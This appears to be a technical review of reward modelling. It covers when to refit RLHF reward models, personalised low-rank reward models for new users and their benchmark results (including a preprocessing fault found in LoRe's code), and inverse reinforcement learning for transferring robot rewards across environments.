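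These results support training in stages more than importance weighting. The theory behind the weights is sound, and in a two-dimensional toy problem, refits with full-strength weights brought the policy close to the best possible one. Strong weights remain unproven for language models. Flattening the weights less, with powers from 0.003 to 0.03, gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.3%, no better than the 74.4% for 0.001.

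### How often to refit

Ackermann and colleagues got better results from refitting the reward model after every 100,000 answers than from refitting it more often. The win rate rose with each additional stage, from 68.6% with two to 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. The researchers suspect that frequent refits hurt because the value network restarts from scratch each time and gives poor guidance until it has learned the new rewards.

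Shorter intervals between reward model updates tend to work better when each update uses fresh labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy using choices simulated by a larger reward model. One version collected all its comparisons from the starting policy and fitted the reward model once. Another fitted a new reward model after every 25,600 comparisons, using answers from the latest policy, and a third adjusted its reward model after every 64. Both outperformed the first, and the researchers report that the benefit of periodic refitting grows as the interval shrinks. Frequent updates may have helped here because the training algorithm has no value network to reset and each update adds new information about the current policy's answers.

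Earlier algorithms with continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer. Their best version also chose which answers to compare. It computed 100 slightly different reward estimates from shared features and picked the pair of answers on which the estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what the single-fit version achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both frequent updates and better-chosen comparisons. The thousandfold reduction that Asghari and colleagues project for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

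Other recent methods update the reward model throughout training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) does so at every iteration, first adjusting the reward model on examples with human feedback and then using it to score the rest. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that feeds the policy's internal features into the reward model so it can adapt efficiently as the policy changes.

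How often to refit the reward model depends on how far the policy has moved and how many comparisons cover its new answers. Developers can look for signs that a refit is due. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between different scorers, and answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also recommends testing the policy with a measure other than the reward model that trained it. If the reward keeps rising while people judging a sample of current answers see no improvement, that is a sign that a refit is due, and their judgements can serve as the first comparisons for it.

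## Reward models adapted to new users

Developers refit a reward model during RLHF to handle new answers from the policy, but the people whose preferences it predicts stay the same. New people can prefer a different answer in the same comparison. This is a concept shift, and it calls for new weights. Fitting a separate reward model to each person typically takes thousands of comparisons per person. Developers can instead learn a few reward functions from many people, hold them fixed, and fit only a short list of weights for each new user.

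### The LoRe formula and its two stages

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, present a simple version of this idea, which they call low-rank reward modeling. They freeze a pretrained reward model and use its 4,096 internal features, h(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. A matrix A turns the features into B basis rewards, and each user u has one weight per basis:

R(x, y) = A·h(x, y)

r_u(x, y) = w_u·R(x, y)

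The weights in w_u cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Everyone shares A, so users differ only in their weights.

The first stage uses comparisons from many "seen" users. It fits A and all of their weights together, minimising the sum over users of each user's average of

−log σ(w_u·[R(x, y_preferred) − R(x, y_rejected)])

When a new user arrives, the second stage holds A fixed and fits only that user's weights, minimising the same loss over the user's comparisons. This is a logistic regression without an intercept, and its inputs are the differences in basis rewards. With five bases and 643 seen users, the first stage fits 23,695 numbers. Each new user adds five weights, only four of which are free because the five add up to 1.

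Suppose answer 1 scores 1.2 higher than answer 2 on the first of two bases and 0.8 lower on the second. A user with weights (0.9, 0.1) has a reward gap of 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so the probability of choosing answer 1 is σ(1.0), or 73%. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the gap is 0.24 − 0.64 = −0.4, and the probability is 40%.

The same example shows that a fit to very few comparisons is unreliable. If w is the weight on the first basis, the gap is 2w − 0.8. When a new user's only comparison so far is a choice of answer 1, the likelihood is highest at w = 1. The user with weights (0.2, 0.8) has a 40% chance of choosing answer 1, and if they do, the fit puts all the weight on the first basis, which matters less to them.

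### Different bases, same rewards

Comparisons cannot determine whether a basis stands for "detail", "brevity" or something else. If we replace the two bases in the example with their sum and their difference, the two answers differ by 0.4 and 2.0 instead of 1.2 and −0.8. The reward gaps are still 1.0 and −0.4 if the first user's weights become (0.5, 0.4) and the second user's become (0.5, −0.3). Any invertible mixing of the bases leaves the gaps unchanged, as long as the weights change to compensate.

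LoRe's restriction on the weights excludes this change because −0.3 is negative, but it doesn't make the bases unique. The two users' own rewards could also serve as the bases. The answers would then differ by 1.0 on the first basis and −0.4 on the second, and the users' weights would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the restriction allows.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem during training, when either the weights or the basis rewards tended to become very large. Penalizing large user weights made training more stable. The penalty still doesn't give each basis a fixed meaning, because rotating the bases leaves it unchanged.

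The ambiguity does not affect predictions, but it means that a user's stored weights are valid only for the bases they were fitted with. Retraining the bases, even on the same data, may change what those weights mean, so the developer has to fit them again.

### First results on simulated and real users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on one set of simulated users and two sets of real ones. The simulated set, PersonalLLM, contains 10,402 prompts, each with answers from eight language models and scores from ten reward models. A simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores. In the most diverse version, where each user roughly follows one of the ten reward models, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices after nine comparisons from each user. A single reward model shared by all users predicted 86.4%. The test favours LoRe because the simulated users follow the formula that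 LoRe assumes. Each comparison also pairs a user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so the choices are clear.

The first set of real users was 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Half supplied comparisons for the first stage, and the other half served as new users with 50 comparisons each. LoRe reached 66.7% on the new workers, against 64.3% for a shared model. The second set was PRISM, in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers. LoRe reached 71.0% on 643 new users, against 61.0% for the shared model. This ten-point gain is surprisingly large given that each new user supplied fewer than four comparisons on average.

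Bose and colleagues also tested two earlier methods on PRISM. PAL mixes shared prototypes to give each user an ideal point in a space of answers, then ranks answers by their distance from that point. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses an encoder network to turn a user's comparisons into a code that the reward model takes as an extra input. On new users, PAL scored 59.0% and VPL 58.2%, both below the shared model.

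### Asking more informative questions

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. Its main addition is a way of choosing which pair of answers to show a new user next. Let d be the list of basis differences for a candidate pair. The uncertainty about that pair is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + Σ p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has already made, p_s is the current predicted probability for comparison s, I is the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H grows in the directions that earlier questions have covered, so the formula favours questions that cover other directions.

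For example, take β = 1 and a user who has judged four pairs, each with basis differences of (2, 0). The user chose the response with the higher first-basis score twice and the other response twice. The fitted weight on the first basis is then zero, every p_s is 0.5, and H has 5 and 1 on its diagonal. A new pair with differences of (2, 0) has an uncertainty of √(4/5), or about 0.9, and one with differences of (0, 2) has an uncertainty of 2, so PReF would ask about the second basis.

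In an experiment with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. PReF also did better than the alternatives on Attributes, a dataset in which a language model plays 84 users, each with two traits such as a preference for short answers. After 20 questions, the simulated users preferred the personalised answer to the original in 85% of cases with PReF, 80% with VPL and 61% with PAL. After five questions, VPL and PReF were about equal.

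Learning PReF's bases requires many people to judge the same pairs of responses, which PRISM's participants did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept PRISM's prompts but had a language model generate the preferences of 50 users for each prompt. Their PRISM results can't be compared with those of studies that used the participants' own choices.

### One forward pass

LoRe, PAL and PReF run an optimisation for each new user. VRF, introduced by Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, uses an encoder instead, as VPL does, but uses the encoder's output to set weights on shared bases. For each comparison, the encoder estimates the user's position in a space of preferences and the variance of that estimate. VRF then averages the positions, giving more weight to those with low variance.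 If the encoder estimates a position of 1 with variance 1 from one comparison, and 3 with variance 4 from another, the combined position is 1.4 with variance 0.8. Each basis also has a position and spread in this space, and the user's weight on a basis falls as the distance to it grows.

Finding a user's weights takes 0.6 milliseconds with VRF and 83–114 milliseconds with the three methods that use optimisation. These times exclude running the language model on the user's comparisons, which every method must do.

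VRF also makes its predictions less confident when the bases disagree about a pair. If m is the weighted average of the basis differences and s² is their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose the basis differences in the earlier example were four times as large, (4.8, −3.2). For the user with weights (0.9, 0.1), m is 4.0 and s² is 5.76, so the correction lowers the probability from 98% to 90%. Because this variance measures disagreement between the bases rather than uncertainty about the user, someone with well-established mixed tastes gets the same correction as a newcomer with the same weights.

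VRF was better calibrated than a shared model on PRISM, with a calibration error of 2.7 points compared with 8.4. On the Reddit summaries with 150 comparisons per seen user, VRF's error was slightly higher than the shared model's, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6.

### A learned starting point

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the optimisation but shorten it to a single step. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), learns starting weights w₀ that suit new users after a small adjustment:

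1. Split each seen user's comparisons into 10% for adapting and 90% for checking.
2. Start from w₀ and take one gradient step on the first part.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the second part.
4. Change w₀ and the bases to lower that loss, giving more influence to users with a high loss.

Training for a new user also starts at w₀ and takes only one or a few steps. Stopping this early has much the same effect as shrinking the new weights towards the old ones.

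The single step that adapts the weights to a new user may be too small to matter. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM, and Adam's first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate. If the optimiser restarts for every user, one step leaves each of a new user's weights within about 0.001 of its starting value in w₀. Most of MRM's gain could then come from better shared bases. However, its accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, which suggests that it adapts to them somewhat.

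Giving extra influence to users with a high loss only slightly raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below chance, but random variation can push the lowest scores that far down even when the model doesn't have anyone's tastes backwards. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%.

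Test-time training means updating a model's parameters on new data when it is already in use. Fitting a few weights is a very limited form of it. Cai and colleagues tried a larger update, replacing the weighted bases with a single small network and updating all of its parameters for each user. Accuracy on new PRISM users was 63.8%, compared with 64.9% for MRM and 64.2% for a shared model that didn't adapt. With so few comparisons per person, the larger update did not improve accuracy.

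### LoRe in later studies

Cai et al. and Lee et al. both reran LoRe as a baseline. The table shows percentage accuracy on new users. The PersonalLLM rows are for its most diverse version, and the Reddit rows are for 150 comparisons per seen user.

| Dataset | Users | Study | Shared model | LoRe | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | Bose and colleagues | 86.4 | 93.3 | – |
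| PersonalLLM | Simulated | Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 (VRF) |
| Reddit summaries | Real | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | – |
| Reddit summaries | Real | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 (MRM) |
| Reddit summaries | Real | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 (VRF) |
| PRISM | Real | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | – |
| PRISM | Real | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 (MRM) |
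| PRISM | Real | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 (VRF) |

Accuracies are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different base models and splits. LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM became a small disadvantage in both later studies. Its advantage on the Reddit summaries shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6.

The newer methods beat the shared model in every row, but by only 0.7 to 2.0 points on real users. They also change how the shared parts of the model are trained, so the gains may not come from the personal weights. Giving each user someone else's weights would settle this. If accuracy stayed the same, the personal weights would contain nothing specific to the user.

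### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason for LoRe's original results. The preprocessing code that Bose and colleagues released stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected answer was inserted into the conversation with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The test comparisons had the same fault, which inflated held-out accuracy too.

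Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way and removed 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected answer. LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They also corrected code that was meant to keep the bases close to the pretrained model's reward direction but loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead.

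According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear how. The April 2025 paper reports 71% on PRISM, while the released code produces 98%, so the published experiments may have used a different version of the code or had the fault in only part of the data. In either case, the later results on PRISM are good reason to disregard the 71%.

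### Separating the population from the individual

Eldagla and colleagues' own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

r_u(x, y) = h(x, y)·V(w̄ + δ_u)

V contains the bases, w̄ holds the population's weights and δ_u is the user's deviation from them. The weights can be negative, and separate penalties keep the shared and personal parts small. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, called the population direction. Comparing this model with the full one shows what the personal weights add.

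Most of their experiments use Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from 15,000 participants in five countries. They selected 200 users with at least 50 English comparisons each and a median of 225. The features came from a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters, which was 64.0% accurate by itself. RBD raised this by 3.0 points, while LoRe, with the faults corrected, lowered it by 3.2. LoRe had memorised its training data, scoring 99.5% on it and 61% on held-out comparisons. RBD scored 72.5% and 67%.

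All of RBD's gain came from the population direction. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same without the penalty, so the penalty was not suppressing the deviations. The result also held when the test was restricted to the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons.

The researchers then tested transfer to new people. They fitted V and w̄ to 140 users, froze both, and fitted only δ_u for the other 60. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations across three random seeds.

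| Comparisons per new user | Population weights | With fitted deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.64 | 65.40 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.64 | 65.50 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.64 | 66.30 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.64 | 66.11 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Fitting a deviation did not improve the average at any sample size. The loss of 1.24 points at five comparisons may be chance, since it is smaller than its standard deviation. The population weights transferred well to people they had not been fitted to, scoring 2.9 points above the pretrained model's 63.76%.

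A population direction fitted to PRISM did not transfer to Community Alignment, where it scored 59.8%, below the pretrained model's 63.6% on the same split. A direction fitted to Community Alignment itself scored 70.5%. The people, prompts and answers all differ between the two datasets, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the drop.

### Recovering planted preferences

A method that finds no personal preferences may be unable to detect them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users who wanted different things from the same answers. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of their choices, while a separate direction for each user predicted 91%. With a single basis, RBD reached 89% because its signed weights let one user reward what another penalised, while LoRe stayed near chance at 51%. LoRe caught up when given two bases, since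 one can point in the opposite direction to the other.

They also planted preferences in the features of real PRISM answers. They chose a direction in the feature space, removed the existing preference along it, and added a signal that half of the users liked and the other half disliked. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. Personal directions scored 88%, and a single shared direction scored 57%.

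Even the weakest planted signal was very strong, at half the median length of the difference between two answers' features. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of its length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as large. Real features are not spread so evenly, but the experiment mainly shows that RBD can find a dominant preference. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the features encode differently.

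### Too little data, weak differences or the wrong features

Lack of data can explain the results for new users with five or ten comparisons. Suppose the basis differences have a typical size of 1. Each comparison then adds at most 1/4 to the information about a weight, so after n comparisons the weight's standard error is at least 2/√n, or 0.89 for five comparisons and 0.28 for 50. If a person's true weight differs from the population's by 0.3, fitting it without a penalty improves on the population's weight only after about 45 comparisons. With five, the best shrinkage would move the weight a tenth of the way from the population's value to the new estimate.

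A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the seen users of Community Alignment. After the researchers set aside 40% of the conversation turns for validation and testing, a typical user still had about 135 comparisons, enough for a standard error near 0.17. Personal differences large enough to be useful should have raised accuracy at least slightly, if the bases could express them.

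People in these datasets may have only small differences in taste that persist from one comparison to the next. Annotators often disagree, but that doesn't prove their tastes differ. If a pair of answers splits people evenly, everyone might be undecided and choosing at random, or half the people might choose answer 1 with 90% probability and the other half with 10%. Two strangers agree 50% of the time in both cases. If the same person judges the pair twice, the choices agree 50% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. A model can learn useful personal weights only in the second case.

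With datasets that repeat questions in this way, researchers could tell whether the differences between users are weak or the method has failed. Shenfeld and colleagues note that most available datasets do not even have several people judging the same pair. The Reddit results suggest that some stable differences exist, since LoRe slightly outperforms a shared model in all three studies.

The other possible cause is the features, which come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. Such training does little to preserve information about qualities people disagree about, such as how formal an answer is. If that information is missing, more comparisons would not help, but different features might. Lee and colleagues trained all 600 million parameters of their network and beat a shared model on PRISM by 1.4 points. This is consistent with the features being part of the problem, but VRF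 differs from RBD in too many other ways to confirm it.

A single list of weights per person may also be too simple, since someone might want a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a diagnosis. Unless one of the bases captures that combination, the fitted weights average the two preferences and predict neither well.

All of these explanations remain plausible for PRISM, where each person supplied few comparisons. For Community Alignment, weak differences or unsuitable features are more likely than a shortage of data. Either way, a developer with similar data should give new users the population weights and add personal weights only after the personal weights have improved predictions on later comparisons.

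### A study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with real people. They showed each of 28 volunteers 30 prompts, each with two answers to choose between. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's weights on bases learned from the simulated users of Attributes. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

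RBD's experiments tested predictions of users' choices between existing answers, which may differ very little in the ways that matter to a particular user. In this study, PReF instead wrote new answers that deliberately differed in traits such as length and formality, so even a moderate preference could decide the choice. PReF's bases came from simulated users whose preferences concerned exactly these traits, so the bases may also be easier to fit than ones learned from scattered human comparisons.

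The comparison with GPT-4o's default does not prove that the gain came from adapting to each volunteer. If most volunteers liked more detailed answers, a single change for everyone could have won many comparisons. A stronger test would also show each volunteer an answer adapted to another volunteer. Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar test by scoring users with each other's directions. On PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own direction had practically no advantage over someone else's.

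### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the better answer depends on the person asking. It has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human judges rated how well the answers met the user's needs on a scale of 1 to 5, giving 4.8–4.9 to answers that covered the points and 1.4–1.5 to those that avoided them.

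Gemini 3 Flash got the highest score, 75.9%, on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.4% on art and 75.5% on society. By default, the models receive no information about the user, so they can exceed 50% only if the preferred answers are also better in general or recognisable in some other way. Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to overlap between personal needs and general quality. They consider the two answers equally good apart from the personal points, but the judges rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Gemini 3 Flash may also have an advantage in judging answers it wrote.

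Personalised reward models with 8 billion parameters had mixed results. VPL scored 67.3% on lifestyle questions, compared with 57.5% for a shared model trained in the same study, but it scored a point lower than the shared model on art. PAL scored 49–51% in all three areas, no better than guessing.

The benchmark shows that a general reward model can miss what a particular person needs, but it cannot show whether LoRe or RBD would do better. It has only one question per user, so there are no earlier comparisons to fit weights to. The points are also specific to each question. A person who wants a film's historical background explained in one answer may not want history in the next, and fixed weights cannot represent that. Testing a method like LoRe would require several comparisons from each person to fit the weights, and later comparisons on other questions to check them.

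## Robot reward functions moved to new tasks, settings and bodies

A reward model for a language model usually scores one finished answer, whereas a robot's reward function scores every step and the robot chooses actions to maximise the total of future scores. This adds another way for a transferred reward to fail. A function can explain a person's behaviour perfectly in one building and still send the robot the wrong way in another, because it partly learned the first building's floor plan.

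The state describes the situation, such as where the robot and the objects are. The dynamics determine which state follows each action. The robot maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current step and the discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count less. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward an expert was maximising from the expert's demonstrations.

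### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. In the discounted sum, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, so over a long run only −Φ of the starting state remains. This changes the total for every course of action from that state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Designers use this potential-based shaping to speed up learning, for example by giving a robot extra reward for getting closer to its goal.

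Demonstrations of the best behaviour cannot distinguish the reward functions r and r̂, which is a nuisance for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why the difference matters once the dynamics change.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. The left door leads to a charging dock and the right door to a closet, and the robot stays in whichever room it enters. Its true reward is 1 for every step at the dock and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, being at the dock is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and taking the left door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. These values can serve as the potential, with Φ = 9 for the hall, 10 for the dock and 0 for the closet.

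| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Right door | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
| A step at the dock | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| A step in the closet | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

The left door is better by 9 under both the true reward and the shaped reward, so the robot goes left. In a second building the two rooms are swapped, and the right door is better by 9 under the true reward. But a program that has stored the shaped reward for each state and action still penalises the right door by 9 and the left door by nothing, so the robot goes left again and ends up in the closet.

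The transfer fails because the stored score for each door includes the value of the room that used to be behind it. Shaped rewards recalculated with the new destinations would favour the right door.

### Recovering a reward from one environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much one expert's behaviour leaves open. They assume that the expert chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. With two actions, the probability of the first is σ((Q1 − Q2)/λ), where Q is the value of taking an action and then continuing in the same way, and λ sets how random the choices are. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with long-term values in place of rewards. For any policy π and any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward produces that policy with those values:

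r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. With three rooms and two actions, a reward consists of six numbers. The expert's choice probabilities determine three of them, and further observation cannot determine the other three. Comparisons between answers from a language model similarly leave one constant per prompt undetermined, but that constant never affects a choice between two answers. Here the undetermined numbers enter the reward through T, so they can affect choices when T changes.

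Fu and colleagues reduce the freedom by restricting the reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a network to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning robot, while the robot learns to make steps that pass for the expert's. The network scores each step with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g takes only the state as input, and h captures the reward shaping. For a new environment, the developer discards h and trains a new policy on g.

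This recovers the true reward up to a constant if three conditions hold: the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the example, the dock and the closet are linked because the robot can reach either in one step from the hall. The hall is linked to neither because no step leads into it. Every run therefore spends exactly one step in the hall, so demonstrations cannot show the reward for that step. If the robot could also wait in the hall, all three rooms would be linked.

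Fu and colleagues also prove the converse for tasks of this kind, that a learned reward that works under all dynamics can depend only on the state. This restriction is a drawback when the actions themselves matter, for instance because they use energy. The state-only version of AIRL scored lower than the unrestricted version on each of four simulated tasks without transfer. The smallest drop was from 139 to 136 and the largest from 1,840 to 892.

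Their transfer tests also ran in simulation and measured behaviour. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a gap in the wall had moved from one side to the other. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, while rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the old, blocked route. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy retrained on the state-only reward turned the body around and crawled on the hind legs. It scored 130, well above the −59 from copying the old policy but well below the 316 from retraining on the true reward.

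### Watching experts in several environments

If the reward may depend on actions, an expert's behaviour in one environment is not enough to determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for "sufficiently different" that a computer can run. Two environments with n states have 2n unknown values, one for each state in each environment. Requiring one reward to explain both experts' behaviour gives an equation for every state and action. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when these equations have rank 2n − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom.

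The two buildings with swapped rooms give a rank of 4, but the rank would have to be 5. Watching an expert in both buildings shows how much better the dock is than the closet, but not how the hall compares with them. Adding a third building, where one door of the dock leads back to the hall, would show that too.

Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days would not affect an expert's choices, so those choices cannot reveal it. The bonus would not affect a robot's choices either, so missing it does no harm, and a robot often doesn't need the reward to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces the best policy in a third environment, even though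 other rewards fit the two experts too.

Real demonstrations are finite, so it also matters how much the environments differ. In each environment, a whole set of rewards explains the expert's behaviour equally well. Principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to more dimensions, measure how differently two such sets are oriented. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to a reward keeps it in the same set. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the larger the second-smallest angle, the better a reward learned from two experts transfers to a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this theory that demonstrations from very different environments support transfer to many others, while a reward learned in one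 environment transfers reliably to another with nearly the same dynamics.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a developer who can observe an expert in any chosen environment needs few environments to infer the expert's reward function. For a reward on d states, the number needed to estimate it to within ε grows only with log(d/ε). These guarantees assume that the expert follows a known rule for choosing actions, but people's choices are less regular than such a rule implies.

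A home robot also faces changes that these theorems do not cover, such as a stove heating up, an unfamiliar object appearing on the table, or the owner buying a different robot arm. Three recent systems handle such changes by keeping different parts of the reward.

### Fixed features and new weights

A person's wish for safety stays the same when a stove heats up, but the robot's distance from the stove starts to matter. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) puts this dependence into the features so that the weights can stay simple. It starts with easily understood features, such as distance to the stove, each scaled from 0 to 1. For each feature, a small network takes the feature's value and the whole state as input and outputs a "calibrated" value. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated values.

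One position is above the stove, with a stove distance of 0.2 and a laptop distance of 0.9. A second position has a stove distance of 0.9 and a laptop distance of 0.6. The weights are 1 for the stove and 0.5 for the laptop, and only the stove feature depends on context. When the stove is off, every stove distance counts as 1, so the first position scores 1.45 and the second scores 1.30. When the stove is fully hot, the researchers' formula for simulated users changes 0.2 to 0 and 0.9 to 0.61. With the same weights, the scores become 0.45 and 0.91, so the robot should keep away from the stove.

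To train a calibrated feature, such as distance to the stove, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one respects that feature better, or whether they are equal. Each feature's network is trained on about 100 such answers and then frozen. To learn a new overall preference, the robot only has to fit new weights on the features, using a few ordinary comparisons, much as LoRe fits new weights on fixed bases for users of language models. Unlike LoRe's bases, each feature has a fixed meaning, because people answered questions about it specifically.

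The accuracy tests used simulated people and a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The baseline learned one shared representation from up to 50 training preferences, with the same total number of questions. The table gives the percentage of state pairs that each reward ordered correctly when context affected all three features, averaged over ten new preferences. The baseline figures are for its best variant.

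| Object carried | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Baseline, 5 | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Baseline, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| Cup | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Utensil | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

When context affected only one feature, the advantage at five comparisons was larger, 5.9 to 14.9 points. Part of this advantage came from the design, because all the training questions were about the feature that context affected. The simulated preferences were also exact weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes.

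Freezing the calibrated features gave higher accuracy than updating them along with the weights, especially with few comparisons. For the baseline, freezing made little difference with five or ten comparisons, and the unfrozen version did better with more. This fits the bias-variance trade-off in updating risk models.

Twelve volunteers then taught two features of the utensil task, still with a simulated robot. They rated how well each feature matched their wishes on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the unmodified features, 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100. Their wishes differed, and one volunteer wanted the arm to avoid the space directly above the stove even when the stove was off. The ratings are evidence that people can teach such features, but nobody refitted reward weights for the volunteers or had a robot act on them.

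The method also missed some of the cases it was meant for. The learned features did not become fully irrelevant when the stove was completely off or the cup was empty, because random pairs of states rarely included those conditions.

### A fixed reward and translated objects

A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush has no score for modelling clay. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, keep both the features and the weights and change what the reward receives as input. A language model, GPT-4o, does the translation:

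1. It reads numerical records of the person's demonstrations next to records of a default motion in the same scenes, and infers what the person wanted, such as packing art supplies.
2. It names the property that the relevant objects share, phrased as a yes-or-no question.
3. It matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a "distractor".
4. The old reward scores the new motion as if the matched training objects were in it. The positions stay as they are.

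Clay is therefore treated as a paintbrush, and a toothbrush is treated as a distractor. If the inferred intent were to set aside painting supplies, clay would be a distractor too. A hospital has a similar matching problem when it connects its records to the inputs of Epic's sepsis model, but the meaning of each input is known in advance.

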